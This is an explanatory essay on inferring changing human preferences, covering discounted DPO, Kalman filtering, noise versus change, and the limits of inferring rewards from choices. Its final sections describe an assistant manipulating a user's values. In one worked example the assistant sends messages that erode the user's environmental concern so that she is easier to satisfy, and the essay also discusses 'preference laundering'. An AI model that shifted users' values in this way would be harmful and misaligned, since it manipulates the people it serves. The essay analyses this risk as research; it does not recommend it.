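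### Giving older comparisons less weight

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of ratings. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, so it no longer matters how generous they are with stars. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these choices without first building a separate reward model. It treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

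$$r(x,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this training, and $\tau$ is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. DPO adjusts the language model until the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

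DPO treats a choice from three years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time, and call their method Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization. The training changes by only one factor. If $h_i$ is the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, made at time $t_i$, the loss at the present time $T$ is

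$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_i}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, each comparison has 5 percent less weight than one made a step later. A steady-state Kalman filter discounts old measurements at the same rate if its gain is 0.05. For a random walk measured once per step, that gain is optimal when the standard deviation of the process noise is about 5 percent of the observation noise's. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore amounts to an assumption about how fast people's preferences change.

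The theory gives a rule for choosing it. If $B$ is an upper limit on the total change in the model's ideal parameters over $T$ steps, and $d$ is the number of parameters, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

so faster change calls for faster forgetting. For a fixed $B$, their bound on the loss in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, which means that halving it takes 16 times as much data. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows along with the data and the bound doesn't shrink at all. The rule also requires the developer to know $B$, which is the old problem of choosing $Q$ in another form.

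Unlike a Kalman filter, the method produces no variance, so the developer can't tell from the trained model which preferences rest on thousands of recent comparisons and which on a handful of old ones, or when to collect more. The method also discounts all older preferences at the same rate, whether or not they have changed. The trained model is fixed, so the developer has to retrain it to keep following people's preferences after its release.

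In the experiments, nobody actually changed their mind. Son and colleagues simulated preference drift over 100 time steps, mainly with the language model Llama 2:

- They took survey answers from the United States and gradually blended them into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted more than 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55 percent for ordinary DPO.
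- They labelled comparisons with one automatic reward model and then switched to another partway through. The later the switch and the more the two reward models disagreed, the bigger the advantage, up to about 20 percentage points.
- They changed the labels on a third dataset from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When the change was gradual, the advantage was more than 10 points.

The gain after a late switch follows almost directly from the weights. If the labels change at step 81, only 20 percent of the comparisons are up to date, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ they carry 65 percent of the weight. For sudden switches in the third dataset, the formula for $\gamma$ included the time of the switch, which no developer would know for real users. In the survey experiment, writing the time into the prompt made no meaningful difference.

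### Forgetting only what was wrong

Suppose Nadia starts to prefer short answers from a chatbot but still wants them to be accurate. A method with a single rate of forgetting discards what it had learned about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget only the preference that changed. The system chooses one of several candidate answers and learns from the user's rating of it.

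It keeps an uncertainty matrix that works much like the covariance matrix of a filter without process noise, so each rating makes it smaller. But if a prediction misses by an unusual amount for that user, the system adds

$$\eta\,e^2\,g\,g^\top$$

to the matrix. Here $e$ is the prediction error, $g$ is the vector of learned features for that user and answer, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The uncertainty grows only in the direction of $g$, and a cap keeps it from exceeding its initial level. A Kalman filter instead adds the same $Q$ at every step, whatever the data. The matrix here also has a different job from a filter's covariance: it encourages the system to try answers it is unsure about, while ordinary gradient training updates the predictions.

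The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models. To simulate changing preferences, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed the rating scale for half of the users, so their favourite answers became their least favourite. After this reversal, the answers PEARL chose had an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same system without the added uncertainty reached 0.616, the best method that used only a window of recent data reached 0.560, and random choice reached 0.542. When preferences did not change, PEARL scored 0.681, almost the same as a system that always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

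This is good evidence that the method recovers from large errors, but not that it can distinguish a changed preference from an unchanged one, because inverting a user's ratings reverses all their preferences at once. A test closer to the intended use would change Nadia's preference about length and keep her preference about accuracy the same. The system also added uncertainty after about 40 percent of interactions, so it must often have reacted to ordinary noise.

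### A jury with new members

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) tracks the views of a society rather than those of individuals. The concern is that, because retraining is expensive, an AI system trained on today's moral views could keep enforcing them after most people have changed their minds.

The method first uses a large set of comparisons to learn a few reward functions $V_1,\dots,V_K$, called bases, which score answers in different ways. The reward function of person $n$ is a weighted sum of them:

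$$R_n = w_{n1}V_1 + \dots + w_{nK}V_K$$

The bases then stay fixed, so a new person's reward function requires only $K$ weights, which the system can fit from a few comparisons. To answer a question, the AI system drafts several candidate answers, a jury of these personal reward functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer periodically recruits new people, fits their weights, and adds their reward functions to the jury. The method doesn't check whether the preferences of earlier recruits have changed. Freedman deliberately leaves open whether a society's values change because individuals change their minds or because new people replace old ones.

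One version removes jurors after $\omega$ rounds of recruitment. If the distribution of values moves by at most $\delta$ per round, outdated jurors add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury and the population. Increasing $\omega$ makes this error larger but also makes the jury bigger, which reduces sampling error. The same trade-off between noise and outdated data sets a Kalman filter's memory.

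The tests use simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person weighs six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire, including care, equality and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. For instance, the largest 16th-century group values purity and opposes equality, while the largest 21st-century group does the reverse. The fitted reward functions ordered 86 to 91 percent of pairs of answers the same way as the true reward functions. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

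These results show that the pipeline responds to a change in values if the change fits the six concerns. Freedman notes that researchers have validated these concerns across present-day populations, but not across time. A new moral concern, like Nadia's about animal testing, might fall outside the fixed bases. The error bound wouldn't include that concern, because the bound measures each person's values only by the closest combination of the bases.

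### When a better prediction isn't about values

A model of a person's preferences can become outdated within days. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's kidney allocation decisions from one session and tested it on decisions from later sessions. For the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the model's prediction error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. The error rose less for the other participants. An up-to-date estimate would therefore help predict what some people choose next.

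But many kinds of change can make recent data more useful. Suppose Nadia starts giving nature documentaries five stars. She may have come to care about the environment, or she may just enjoy the photography. She may be in a good mood this month, or the site may have started showing her better documentaries. In each case, a filter that raises its estimate will predict her next rating better than one that doesn't.

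The PRISM data give some reason to doubt that people's stated preferences match the ones behind their ratings. Participants had said in a survey how much they cared about eight qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and "values". Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy expected that the more a quality influenced someone's ratings, the larger the prediction errors would be after they reversed those ratings. The correlation between stated importance and error was weak for helpfulness, at 0.18, and −0.07 for "values". They suggest that people were describing how they would like to be. It's also possible that rating chatbot answers gives people few chances to act on their values.

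A stronger test would use one kind of choice to predict another. If Nadia's ratings reflect a new concern for the environment, the estimate should also help predict whether she pays more for green detergent or takes the train instead of flying. It shouldn't help predict those choices if she only likes the photography. None of the recommender or language-model experiments above tested this, because each one used a single kind of rating or comparison to predict more of the same kind.

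## Telling changed preferences apart from noise, mistakes and changed beliefs

Nadia's answers to the assistant's weekly question vary because her weight moves and because she answers carelessly. The assistant never sees her weight, but a long enough record of answers shows how much each cause contributes. It has to look at the change from one answer to the next:

$$d_k = y_k - y_{k-1} = w_k + v_k - v_{k-1}$$

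Here $w_k$ is the process noise and $v_k$ the observation noise, as before. Pollock's *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* derives that these changes have variance $Q + 2R$, neighbouring changes have covariance $-R$, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. The covariance is negative because a careless answer that is too high causes a rise one week and a fall the next, whereas a real increase in her weight causes a rise without a later fall. The assistant can therefore get $R$ from the covariance, and then $Q$ by subtracting $2R$ from the variance. With the earlier values, $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the variance is 2.01 and the covariance is $-1$.

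Subtracting two large numbers to find a small one works badly with limited data. After two years of weekly answers, this estimate of $Q$ has a typical error of about 0.28, almost thirty times $Q$ itself. A better method is to run the Kalman filter with many candidate values of $Q$ and $R$ and keep the pair that makes the observed innovations most probable. Its typical error, by the standard large-sample formula, is about 0.009 after two years and 0.004 after ten. Even with this method, the assistant needs ten years to learn $Q$ to within about 40 percent, and $Q$ has to stay constant throughout.

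Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would reveal it, and estimable if the available data are enough to do so. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 observations of a hidden state that tends to return to its average. In about 30 percent of the series, the errors in the estimated state were more than 50 percent larger with the fitted parameters than with the true ones. The results were worst when the observation noise was much larger than the process noise, which is when an observer most needs a filter. The fitted observation noise was often close to zero, so the filter treated measurement errors as real movement. Fixing the observation noise at its true value reduced the share of series with such large errors to 5 percent. The problems were milder for a pure random walk, which is the better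 case for Nadia.

The separation also assumes that nothing else moves the hidden state. Engineers call an outside influence of unknown size and timing an unknown input. *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs* (Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions that a system must meet for an observer to identify both variances despite such inputs. *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) reports that one common method, which fits the covariances of the innovations, has no unique solution when there are unknown inputs. If advertising campaigns could push Nadia's weight by any amount in any week, they could account for all of its movement, and $Q$ could be zero.

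### Noise that lasts

The calculation above counts anything that persists as a change in the hidden state. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, explain that only persistence distinguishes process error from measurement error in psychological data, so the distinction depends on how often the researcher measures. The effect of a snack on concentration may last from one minute to the next but not until tomorrow, so it counts as part of the process if measurements come every minute and as measurement error if they come daily. In the daily mood records of eight women, they attributed roughly 30 to 50 percent of the variance to measurement error, depending on the person.

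Suppose Nadia's weight never changes, but stress at work pushes her answers up or down by about 0.24 euros, and each push fades by half in six and a half weeks. The variance and covariance of the weekly changes in her answers then give $R = 1.00$ and $Q = 0.01$, the same values they would give if her preferences followed a random walk.

With a very long record, we could eventually distinguish these two cases, because the effect of stress stays within limits while a random walk does not. But preferences can also return to a long-run level. A mean-reverting preference with careless answers leads to the same equations for $y_k$ as a fixed preference with mean-reverting stress and careless answers, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of data on her answers.

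Habit causes similar confusion in purchases. Suppose Nadia has no preference between two detergents, but having bought one last time adds 2 to its utility. With $\beta = 1$ she repeats her last purchase 88 percent of the time, so she buys the same detergent about eight times in a row before switching. The assistant that assumes a 5 percent chance of a switch, which needed only three green purchases in a row, would conclude that her values change every couple of months. The shop can help separate habit from preference by replacing the green detergent with a new brand that has the same ingredients. A shopper who cares about harm will buy the new brand for those ingredients, but one who bought the old brand out of habit may not.

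### Carelessness or a weaker preference

Since only the product of the choice consistency $\beta$ and the weight $w$ affects choices between detergents at the same price, Nadia buys the green one exactly as often after becoming three times less consistent as after her weight falls to a third. Choices that involve money can tell the two apart, as long as her weight on price stays at $-1$:

| Choice | Before ($\beta = 1$, $w = 1.5$) | More careless ($\beta = 1/3$, $w = 1.5$) | Weaker preference ($\beta = 1$, $w = 0.5$) |
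|---|---|---|---|
| Same price: buys the one with 1 unit less harm | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| Same harm: buys the one that costs 2 euros less | 88% | 66% | 88% |
| Buys the one with 2 units less harm for 2 euros more | 73% | 58% | 27% |

Carelessness affects all her choices, whereas a weaker concern for the environment affects only those that involve harm. An assistant that holds $\beta$ fixed can't use this difference and will mistake a careless month for a change in her values.

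However, Nadia may have had a pay rise, after which neither a euro nor a unit of harm matters as much to her as before. If both weights fall to a third, every figure in the table is the same as for carelessness. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show the reverse effect in a simulated grid with two prizes. With $\beta$ unchanged, the agent acts more like a perfect planner when both prizes are worth 4 than when both are worth 1. An observer can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the scale, as *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* does by setting the variance of the hidden state to 1, but this only chooses the units and doesn't show whether the person cares less or pays less attention. The ambiguity doesn't affect how the assistant trades price against harm, which depends only on the ratio of the weights, but it matters when the assistant has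 to compare Nadia's wishes with something that isn't on its list, such as the trouble of going to another shop.

### A changed belief

The client who cut their stock holdings from 62.5 to 50 percent may have become more cautious, with $\gamma$ rising from 2 to 2.5, or may just expect an excess return of 4 percent instead of 5. Or the client may expect the same return but think volatility has risen from 20 to 22.4 percent. We can't tell from one portfolio which of these has changed.

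The right response depends on the explanation. If the client has become more cautious, 50 percent is the right share. If the client has only become pessimistic, and the adviser has good reason to expect 5 percent, then 62.5 percent is still right and the client needs better information. The Kalman filter for $\log\gamma$ would attribute the whole change to risk aversion, because its observation model treats the client's beliefs as known.

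The adviser could offer a bet with known odds, so that beliefs about the stock market don't affect the answer. On a fair coin toss that could lose 10 percent of their wealth, an investor with $\gamma = 2$ requires a possible gain of at least 12.5 percent, and one with $\gamma = 2.5$ requires 13.3 percent. Few people could answer precisely enough for this to work. It may be easier to look at the client's other risky investments. Higher risk aversion should reduce them all, while pessimism about stocks should reduce only stocks. This test fails if the client has become pessimistic about all of them.

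The same can happen to Nadia. Suppose she reads an article and comes to believe that the green detergent does only 0.2 units less harm than the ordinary one, when the true figure is 1. Her weight is still 1.5, but her choices now depend on $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, and she buys the green one 57 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. An assistant that uses the true figure will conclude that her weight has fallen to 0.3.

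In extreme cases, a person's beliefs can reverse what a choice appears to show about their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob bets as if he holds that pair, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help tell them apart, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such evidence already rely on many assumptions about how others think.

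### Repeated questions about kidneys

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how much these problems affect real people. They invited participants to five online sessions of 60 comparisons each, up to three days apart. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new random order so that participants would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five.

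People changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split or when they took more features into account, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, but the logistic choice rule also predicts more changes in difficult cases, even with fixed preferences. Under this rule, someone gives their less usual answer 6 percent of the time when $\beta$ times the utility difference is about 2.8, and 20 percent of the time when it is about 1.4. So these rates don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

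The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on thousands of random cases. Agreement between the models, corrected for chance, fell as the time between sessions increased, though the correlation was weak at −0.12 (the paper's text mistakenly calls it positive). This decline is better evidence of real change, because random errors alone would make two models disagree equally whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. But the decline could still reflect growing boredom.

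They then divided the participants at the median, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of their fitted models:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
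| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their importance a lot |

The last group also answered faster than the third, which suggests less careful thought. Inconsistent answers make it harder to fit a model to 60 comparisons, so some of these people may have unstable models for that reason alone.

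Keswani and colleagues report that small neural networks trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

The least stable group's error also grew a little after training. For networks trained on the first session, the regression puts this group's error about 10 points above the most stable group's at the start of testing, and about 14 points above it 240 questions later. Most of the gap therefore existed before preferences had much time to change, which suggests that its main cause was inconsistent answers or ways of deciding that the networks couldn't represent.

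Repeating a comparison within a session also helps separate noise from change. Suppose a participant prefers patient A and chooses A 90 percent of the time. Any two of their answers will differ 18 percent of the time, whether they come from the same session or different ones. Suppose they then change their mind between sessions and choose B 90 percent of the time. Two answers from the same session will still differ 18 percent of the time, but an answer from before the change will differ from one after it 82 percent of the time. The rate within sessions measures noise, and the increase across sessions measures change, much as $R$ and $Q$ do. But someone who is tired for a whole session will give similar answers within it and different ones the next day, so noise that lasts a whole session again looks like change.

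Even a well-established change can have more than one possible cause. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should probably learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought as they went along, which would make the later answers better. People who kept using many features may not have settled on a view yet, or may believe that such a serious decision requires weighing everything. Keswani and colleagues argue that we can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, because choices contain no information about why someone changed. They call this an apparent "fundamental limitation" of learning preferences from choices.

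Giving recent choices more weight suits a person whose views have developed, and a method that tolerates noise suits one who is distracted, so a developer has to know which kind of person it is to choose between them. The study's participants were members of the public who answered questions about imaginary patients over about two weeks at most, so it provides little evidence about how often values change over years.

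### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer with much better data could not work out both what people want and what mistakes they make without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. (This $R$ is unrelated to observation noise.) The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

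They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would add nothing. For any reward function at all, some planner still produces exactly this behaviour. All of the following fit everything Nadia would ever do:

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low prices and less harm | Sensibly, with some ordinary human mistakes |
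| High prices and more harm | By the same rules with the goal reversed, so she consistently works against her own aims |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores preferences |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |

The second row extends the problem with $\beta$ and $w$. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and all the weights leaves every probability in the logistic choice rule the same. Filters avoid this by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is very reasonable, but it isn't inferred from the choices.

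Inferring the wrong reward function from a person's behaviour could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

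1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function also describes the behaviour, because it only has to apply one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The last two rows of the table require only that description and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest explanations. Reversing the signs in the first row also takes only a few extra lines, so the second row is about as simple as the first.
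3. The first row is probably longer than the simplest explanations, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that the same person can change their mind about it. They also consider measures of simplicity that include computing time and find that the problem remains.

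The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. The shortest description of everything Nadia does might well include her preferences in some form. If so, an explanation without any preferences would have little advantage. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, and simplicity can't rule it out.

The argument matters more for ordinary cases than for the idea that Nadia loves pollution and is terrible at getting it, which no designer would seriously consider. If she buys sweets whenever she shops late at night, she may like sweets more at night or have less self-control then. If a client wants fewer stocks after a loss, the adviser has to decide whether that reflects a bias or a preference. People make such judgements all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which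 goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### Using a model of the mistakes

One such assumption is a specific model of the mistakes people make. If the model is right, a bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In the refillable bottle example, if Nadia plans for all ten refills, she will buy the bottle at any weight above 0.80, so an assistant can't tell from the purchase whether her weight is 1.5 or 5. If she only thinks about the first two refills, she will buy it at a weight of 5 but not at 1.5. An assistant that knows she is short-sighted in this way can therefore learn more from her decision.

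If Nadia is short-sighted, has a weight of 1.5 and leaves the bottle on the shelf, an assistant that assumes she plans well will wrongly infer that her weight is below 0.80.

Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the simulated person's rewards, first with the correct model of the bias. In small random environments, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative about the rewards than perfectly rational behaviour was.

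In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook or stayed in lane depending on the reward function, which gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four possibilities to two.

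But when the observer wrongly assumed that the person was rational apart from random noise, as the logistic choice rule does, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, was often much better than assuming random noise, and so was using a slightly wrong model of short-sightedness. A rough allowance for known habits and lapses is therefore probably worth including in an assistant's model, even if nobody can measure them precisely.

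This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the simulated observer was told what kind of bias to expect. Chan and colleagues say they used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer. Any experiment to measure it would need its own assumptions about bias.

Assumptions about the preferences themselves can also help. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards that combine the fewest features, as well as rewards with the fewest switches. Such assumptions rule out many explanations, but they apply to an agent whose planner is already known. They can't be used to tell whether a switch reflects a new goal or a new mistake.

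The assistant could also ask Nadia why she stopped buying the green detergent. She might say that she was in a hurry, that she read it was no better for the environment, or that she no longer thinks it matters. The first answer would suggest noise, the second a changed belief, and the third a changed preference. The assistant can't tell these apart from her purchases alone.

What people say about their reasons is another noisy measurement, though, even when their choices are consistent. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between what people said and what their choices implied was largest in the two groups with the most stable answers, who relied on only a few features but said that more had mattered.

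The assistant can check Nadia's explanation about the article by showing her the correct figures. If she believes them and goes back to the green detergent, the article probably caused her to switch. If she believes them but still buys the ordinary one, it becomes more likely that she cares less about the environment than she used to.

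## When the system that tracks a preference also influences it

Showing Nadia the correct figures is a test, but it may also change what she cares about. So may the order in which the assistant lists products and the products it leaves out. The motion model needs a term for this. Let $u$ be the assistant's action (no longer a utility) and $b$ the strength of its effect on the hidden state:

$$dx = (a\,x + b\,u)\,dt + q\,dB$$

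If the assistant knows $b$ and $u$, it adds the same term to its prediction:

$$dm = (a\,m + b\,u)\,dt + K(dy - c\,m\,dt)$$

The term $bu$ appears in both equations, so it cancels out of the error $x - m$. The error therefore behaves as it would without any influence, and $P$ and the gain don't change. The Kalman-Bucy filter still works when the observer influences the hidden state, as long as the observer knows how large its own effect is.

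Suppose the assistant puts green products at the top of the page every week ($u = 1$), and this raises Nadia's weight by 0.01 euros a week. If the assistant's model includes this effect, the assistant adds 0.01 to its prediction every week and tracks her weight as accurately as before.

### Influence that looks like a change of heart

Suppose the assistant leaves $b$ out of its model. Nadia's weekly answers still pull the estimate up, and with the earlier gain of 0.095 it trails her weight by only about 0.1 euros on average. But the assistant wrongly attributes all of the rise in her weight, from 0.5 to 1.5 over two years, to Nadia. The green page added 1.04 euros in that time, which accounts for the entire rise.

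Personalisation can turn this into a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant features green products more strongly when its estimate $m$ of her weight is higher, with $u = m$. Her weight then rises on average from 0.5 to 1.3 in two years and to 3.4 in four, entirely because of the assistant. A developer who fits the motion model to her answers will probably miss the cause. Since $u$ is nearly equal to $x$, the term $bu$ looks just like $ax$, and the fit will give a positive $a$, as if concern for the environment naturally reinforced itself.

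To separate $b$ from Nadia's own changes, the assistant has to vary $u$ for reasons unrelated to her, for instance by tossing a coin each week. With only one person, this is too slow. Even if the assistant could see her weight exactly, its random movement of 0.1 euros a week would leave $b$ with a standard error of about 0.02 after two years, twice the effect. Comparing groups works much better. If 500 shoppers see the green page for two years, 500 others don't, and each answers the question at the start and at the end, the difference of 1.04 euros between the groups has a standard error of about 0.11. This measures the average effect, though, and Nadia's may be different.

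An assistant can also hold its user back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the assistant's estimate is a moving average of the user's values, like a Kalman filter with a fixed gain $\lambda$. The user adapts to changing circumstances at rate $\ell$, while the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$. If circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, then in the long run

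$$\text{user's lag behind circumstances} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\,\ell}\,v, \qquad \text{estimate's lag behind the user} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $\ell = 0.05$), the user is 40 steps behind the best values for their circumstances, instead of the 20 without the pull. The estimate is 10 steps behind the user in both cases, so a developer who checks only how well the assistant tracks its user would not notice the pull. The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, and nobody measured $\alpha$.

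Recent experiments suggest that $b$ is not zero. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations meant to make participants' moral judgments stricter or more lenient shifted their ratings in the intended direction, and the shifts persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a conversation of at most ten minutes, with no attempt to persuade, temporarily moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a non-interactive AI control did. An assistant that asks Nadia its weekly question in conversation may therefore change her answer by asking.

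### Estimating and acting at the same time

For some problems, an observer can estimate first and then act on the estimate without losing anything. Suppose the assistant decides each week how green a basket to send, and Nadia's loss is the squared gap between the basket $g$ and her weight $x$. The expected loss is

$$E[(g - x)^2] = (g - m)^2 + P$$

The basket affects only the first term, so the best choice is $g = m$, however uncertain the assistant is. The result extends to many weeks and to actions that move the state. If the system is linear with Gaussian noise and the cost is quadratic, the best action is the one that would be best if $x$ were exactly $m$. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. They can also design the estimator and the controller independently, a related result called the separation principle.

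All this requires that the assistant's actions can't change $P$. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces the condition to Bar-Shalom and Tse, who held that certainty equivalence applies if and only if actions don't affect the observer's uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel later refuted the "only if" part with a counterexample in which certainty equivalence holds even though actions affect that uncertainty.

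Corva also gives an example of an action that changes $P$. A sensor gets noisier as the state moves away from zero, with noise variance $1 + x^2$. The predicted variance of the state is 2 whatever the observer does. If the observer keeps the predicted state at 0, the next measurement reduces the variance to 0.67. Moving the predicted state to 2 raises the noise variance from 1 to 5, so the measurement only reduces the variance of the state to 1.43.

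With purchases, the assistant affects $P$ when it chooses which two products to show, because the pair determines how much a choice reveals. If it always puts its best guess next to something Nadia would never buy, it serves her well but learns almost nothing. In 1960, Feldbaum introduced the idea of dual control for actions that must both serve the present goal and probe for information.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 35 percent chance that Nadia's weight is 1.5 and a 65 percent chance that it is 0.5. The wrong detergent costs her the equivalent of 1 euro. If the assistant sends the cheap one without asking, the expected loss is 0.35 euros. Letting her choose causes her 0.20 euros' worth of trouble, and she picks the wrong one 27 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.47 euros. Sending the cheap one is better today. But if the assistant lets her choose and then copies her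 choice, its expected loss on each later purchase falls from 0.35 to 0.27 euros. Letting her choose is therefore worthwhile if at least two more purchases will follow and her weight doesn't change in the meantime. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) isolates the part of the expected future cost that today's action can change, and shows that it accounts for the whole incentive to explore.

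Caution can prevent learning altogether. Suppose a controller wants to bring $x$ to zero and knows the effect of its action only roughly, with mean $\hat b$ and variance $s^2$. The expected squared result, $(x + \hat b u)^2 + s^2u^2$, is smallest at

$$u = -\frac{\hat b\,x}{\hat b^2 + s^2}$$

The controller acts less when its estimate of $b$ is more uncertain. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that such a controller may never act and so never learn $b$. Likewise, an assistant that never features green products because their effect on Nadia is uncertain won't learn what that effect is.

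Some probes deliberately give the user bad outcomes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who learns from experience which of several options is best. If the user misreads a fixed share of the outcomes, their choices are identical to those of an unbiased user in a world with different success rates, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching. But the observer can detect confirmation bias, where the user discounts bad news about a favourite option, by making that option fail several times in a row, because only an unbiased user will give up on it. The proof is sound, but an assistant needs the user's permission before it spoils their purchases to test for bias.

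### Perfect tracking, wrong goal

Now suppose the assistant always knows Nadia's weight exactly and knows how to change it. Her satisfaction with a detergent is 10 plus its utility. With the prices and harms from the first example, a weight of 1.5 gives a satisfaction of 2.5 for the green detergent and 1.5 for the cheap one. A weight of 0.5 gives 3.5 for the green detergent and 4.5 for the cheap one.

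The assistant can choose between two plans over two weeks. It can send the green detergent both weeks, and her weight stays at 1.5. Or it can send the cheap one both weeks and add messages in the first week about how little one household matters. These messages lower her weight to 0.5 by the second week.

| Plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total as she feels it | Total judged with a weight of 1.5 | Total judged with a weight of 0.5 |
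|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green detergent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cheap detergent and messages | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

An assistant that maximises Nadia's total satisfaction sends the messages. A better filter wouldn't help, because there is no estimation error to remove. The messages raise the total because Nadia is easier to satisfy when she doesn't mind pollution. The calculation adds up points from two different sets of preferences as if they meant the same thing. That is questionable, but a system trained on clicks or star ratings does the same.

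A seller with its own interests has even more reason to do this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that such systems might gradually shift preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, which it calls "preference laundering".

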